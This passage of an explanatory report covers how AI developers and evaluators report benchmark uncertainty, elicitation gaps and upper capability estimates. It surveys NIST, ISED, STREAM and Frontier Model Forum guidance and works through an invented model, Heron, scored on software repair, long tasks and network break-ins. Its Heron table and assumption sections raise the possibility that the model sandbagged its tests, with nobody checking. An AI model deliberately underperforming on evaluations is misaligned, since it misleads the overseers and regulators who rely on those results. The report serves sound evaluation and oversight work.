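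The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. In a separate report, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation in a score. NIST applied this method to 22 models on three benchmarks and often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Like METR's intervals, the resulting uncertainty estimates don't allow for better elicitation.

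*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that includes the country's AI Safety Institute, recommends confidence intervals for almost all tests. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may be no better. Even if it answered the same questions and got right everything the first model did, their results would differ on only four questions. If two equally good models had different results on four questions, one of them would get all four right about one time in eight.

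ISED also asks evaluators to describe the model's settings, the test's limitations and any conflicts of interest, but it doesn't ask for an upper bound on what the model can do. Canada belongs to an international network of government AI evaluators, which published its own advice on automated tests in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). That advice doesn't cover tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, so it doesn't explain how to derive an upper estimate from a failed break-in.

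### What companies disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. The reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Two researchers graded most of the tests independently and then settled disagreements as a group. They also invited the companies to challenge the grades.

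At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria they counted, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. (The total is lower than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.)

The accounts of individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. OpenAI's account of one biology test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, but its account of another met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

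The companies often left out different things. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

The version of a test can also change what a reader concludes. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct option, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

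Reed and colleagues highlight three of the criteria that no report met:

- an example question from the test
- full details of elicitation
- concrete conditions that would falsify the company's conclusion

Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't state which combination of results would change its overall conclusion. For an upper estimate, the missing elicitation details are probably the most serious gap, because without them outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could easily get a higher score.

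Three reports from 2025 can't show what companies disclose now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of about 100,000 published results, suggests that basic gaps are still common. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. A missing setting makes a score harder to check, though not necessarily wrong.

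### An example report for an invented model

Heron is an invented language model, and every number and date in the report below is invented too. Heron's developer tested it in September 2026. The hospital wants to use Heron to repair software, and the regulator worries about what else it can do.

| | Repairing the hospital's software | Long programming tasks | Breaking into a hospital network |
|---|---|---|---|
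| Measured estimate and 95% interval | 87% correct (82% to 92%) | 50% time horizon of 5 hours (2.5 to 11 hours) | 0 successes in 50 attempts (0% to 7%) |
| Test conditions | 200 flaws drawn at random from the hospital's records, one attempt each | 150 tasks of up to 40 hours, six runs each, with cheating counted as failure | A defended copy of one network, standard hacking tools, eight hours per attempt, and a version of Heron without safety training |
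| Guaranteed minimum | 82% | None available | None available |
| Upper figure | 91% | 17 hours | None available |
| Support for the upper figure | Statistical guarantee with 95% confidence | Argument | None |
| Main assumptions | The flaws are unrelated, future flaws will be similar, and staff graded the repairs correctly | Better elicitation will raise the horizon by no more than half, Heron did not sandbag, and the human times are accurate | For the measured interval only: the attempts are independent and the tools stay the same |
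| Who checked the assumptions | An outside statistician and the hospital's staff | An outside evaluator checked the human times, but nobody checked for sandbagging | Nobody outside the company |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or when Heron or the hospital's software changes | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026, when the company must repeat the test |
| What would overturn the result | More than 28 or fewer than 3 wrong repairs in the next 100 | A horizon above 17 hours under any elicitation | One successful break-in, which would show that Heron can do it |

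The hospital's measured interval and guaranteed limits are nearly the same because they come from the same random sample. The 95% confidence applies to each limit separately, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold. If the true success rate is between 82% and 91%, the chance of more than 28 wrong repairs in 100 is less than 1%, and so is the chance of fewer than three. Either result would be a good reason to test Heron again.

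The developer calculated the 17-hour figure for programming by multiplying the top of the measured interval, 11 hours, by 1.5 to allow for better elicitation, then rounding the resulting 16.5 hours up. The test includes tasks of up to 40 hours because a suite of shorter tasks might not detect that Heron had passed 17 hours.

The developer has no upper figure for break-ins because it can't tell how likely its testers were to find a method that works. The regulator should read "none available" as a reason for precautions. A blank or a zero would be much easier to mistake for good news.

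Figures need expiry dates because attackers get better tools and the hospital replaces its software. The EU code's requirement to update safety reports partly addresses this. METR (2025) drew on the code to write a sample safety framework for an invented developer, with sections on updating these reports and estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. With a fixed expiry date, an old figure lapses even if nobody remembers to update the report.

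### How the same results can mislead

Suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 15 hours. If Heron's developer left out the upper estimate of 17 hours and reported only the measured horizon of 5 hours, with an interval that ends at 11, Heron would look safely below the threshold. The upper estimate shows that the developer can't rule out a horizon above 15 hours, because the measured interval doesn't account for any improvement in elicitation.

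Merging the two figures would cause different mistakes. If the developer reported a horizon of "5 to 17 hours", many readers would take this for an ordinary confidence interval and might think 5 hours was a cautious minimum. In fact, 5 hours is the central estimate, and the measured interval goes down to 2.5 hours. Readers also couldn't tell that the 17 depends on a judgement about future elicitation.

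The break-in result is even easier to misuse. "Heron succeeds less than 7% of the time, with 97.5% confidence" is valid only for repeated attempts with the same tools on the same copy of a network. Heron might succeed more often for an attacker with better tools. Even if no attacker using Heron could exceed 7% per attempt, that wouldn't be very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying.

Reporting only the guaranteed minimum can also mislead. Suppose a competitor's model also gets 87% of repairs right, but on a random sample of 2,000. Its guaranteed minimum would be about 86%, compared with Heron's 82%. A hospital that saw only the minimums might conclude that the competitor's model was better, when the main difference is that its developer tested it on more repairs.

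### Is a weak upper estimate better than none?

Heron's 17-hour ceiling rests on an assumption that nobody can prove, so a reader could reasonably ask whether the developer should publish the ceiling. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests. It argues that if a developer can't do this, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond its results on those specific tests.

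They list three assumptions for existing models: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, a system that fails the test would also fail the dangerous task, and the elicitation is adequate. They think developers could justify these more easily for misuse by people than for an AI system acting on its own. They fear that tests without justified assumptions will create a false sense of security, and say regulation could stop development when the justification is inadequate.

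The argument for publishing a weak estimate is that the regulator has to decide anyway. If nobody publishes an estimate, people will rely on private guesses, which outsiders can't criticise. A published ceiling can also be publicly shown to be wrong, as METR's projected ceiling for OpenAI's models could have been. Published forecasts also give governments and other organisations time to prepare for new risks, according to McCaslin and colleagues.

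A weak upper estimate seems worth publishing if the regulator uses it only as a reason for more caution. Heron's estimate of 17 hours is above the 15-hour threshold, so it supports adding safeguards. If the threshold were 20 hours, the estimate would be below it but too weak to justify leaving the safeguards out.

The developer can report how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the decision. Heron's estimate assumes that better elicitation will multiply the 11-hour horizon by at most 1.5. The horizon would reach a 20-hour threshold if the true factor were about 1.82 (20 divided by 11). A security expert who has seen better tools double a model's horizon would then know not to rely on the estimate.

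The developer has no defensible multiplier for break-ins. Any number it reported would be a guess, so writing "none available" is more useful.

### How much detail companies can publish safely

A reader needs to know how the testers tried to break into the network before deciding what 50 failures mean. An attacker might want the same information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

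| Who can see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and harmless example tasks |
| Trusted experts and government agencies | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and the elicitation used |
| Only those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model and private test data |

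The level can change with the results. For example, a main finding would normally be public, but the forum would keep it private if it revealed a weakness attackers could exploit.

The two proposals conflict over how much detail about elicitation to publish. STREAM gives full credit only for a highly detailed description, whereas the forum recommends sharing such details only with trusted experts. The forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these details made public, but says there wasn't enough agreement. It suggests that companies might publish the hours they spent on elicitation and their general approach, such as giving the model tools.

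McCaslin and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these positions. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The company then loses no credit for omitting it. For Heron, the public report could give the number of attempts, the time allowed and the general kinds of tools. An independent body could read the prompts and the records of each attempt, and state whether the testers followed good practice.

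According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details are less likely to help anyone cause harm. But if the claim is false, publishing every method that failed would save an attacker the time of trying them. This seems a good reason to have an independent body check the claim before the company publishes the details.

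Secrecy can also protect the test itself. If a company publishes all its questions, later models may learn the answers during training, so ISED suggests keeping a large share of each test private. A report can still include an example question, though Reed and colleagues couldn't find one in any of the three reports. They consider publishing one question much less risky than publishing the whole test, and recommend blacking out dangerous details such as the name of a virus.

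### Who should check the assumptions

Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from different settings rather than mistakes, but a reader with only one result wouldn't know there was a difference to explain.

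According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. If qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exemption could apply to many of the models that most need outside testing.

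Barnett and Thiergart also want third-party experts to review each developer's assumptions. No single expert could review all the assumptions about Heron. A statistician can check whether the 200 flaws were a random sample, but it takes a security specialist to judge whether the hacking tools were good enough, and that specialist may not know whether Heron saw similar tasks in training. Only the developer has that information, so an outside reviewer must either see the training records or take the developer's word.

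The report should name who checked each assumption and state what access they had. It should also disclose any financial or other relationship between the checker and the developer, as ISED recommends for evaluators in general. If nobody checked an assumption, the report should state this, as Heron's report does for sandbagging. The regulator could then send its own experts to look for sandbagging instead of repeating work on the human times.

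Checkers also need enough time. STREAM asks companies to report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, because some past releases allowed only hours or days. A report should also state how long outside reviewers had, since a reviewer with two days to examine Heron's 50 break-in attempts could easily miss a simple mistake in the testers' tools.
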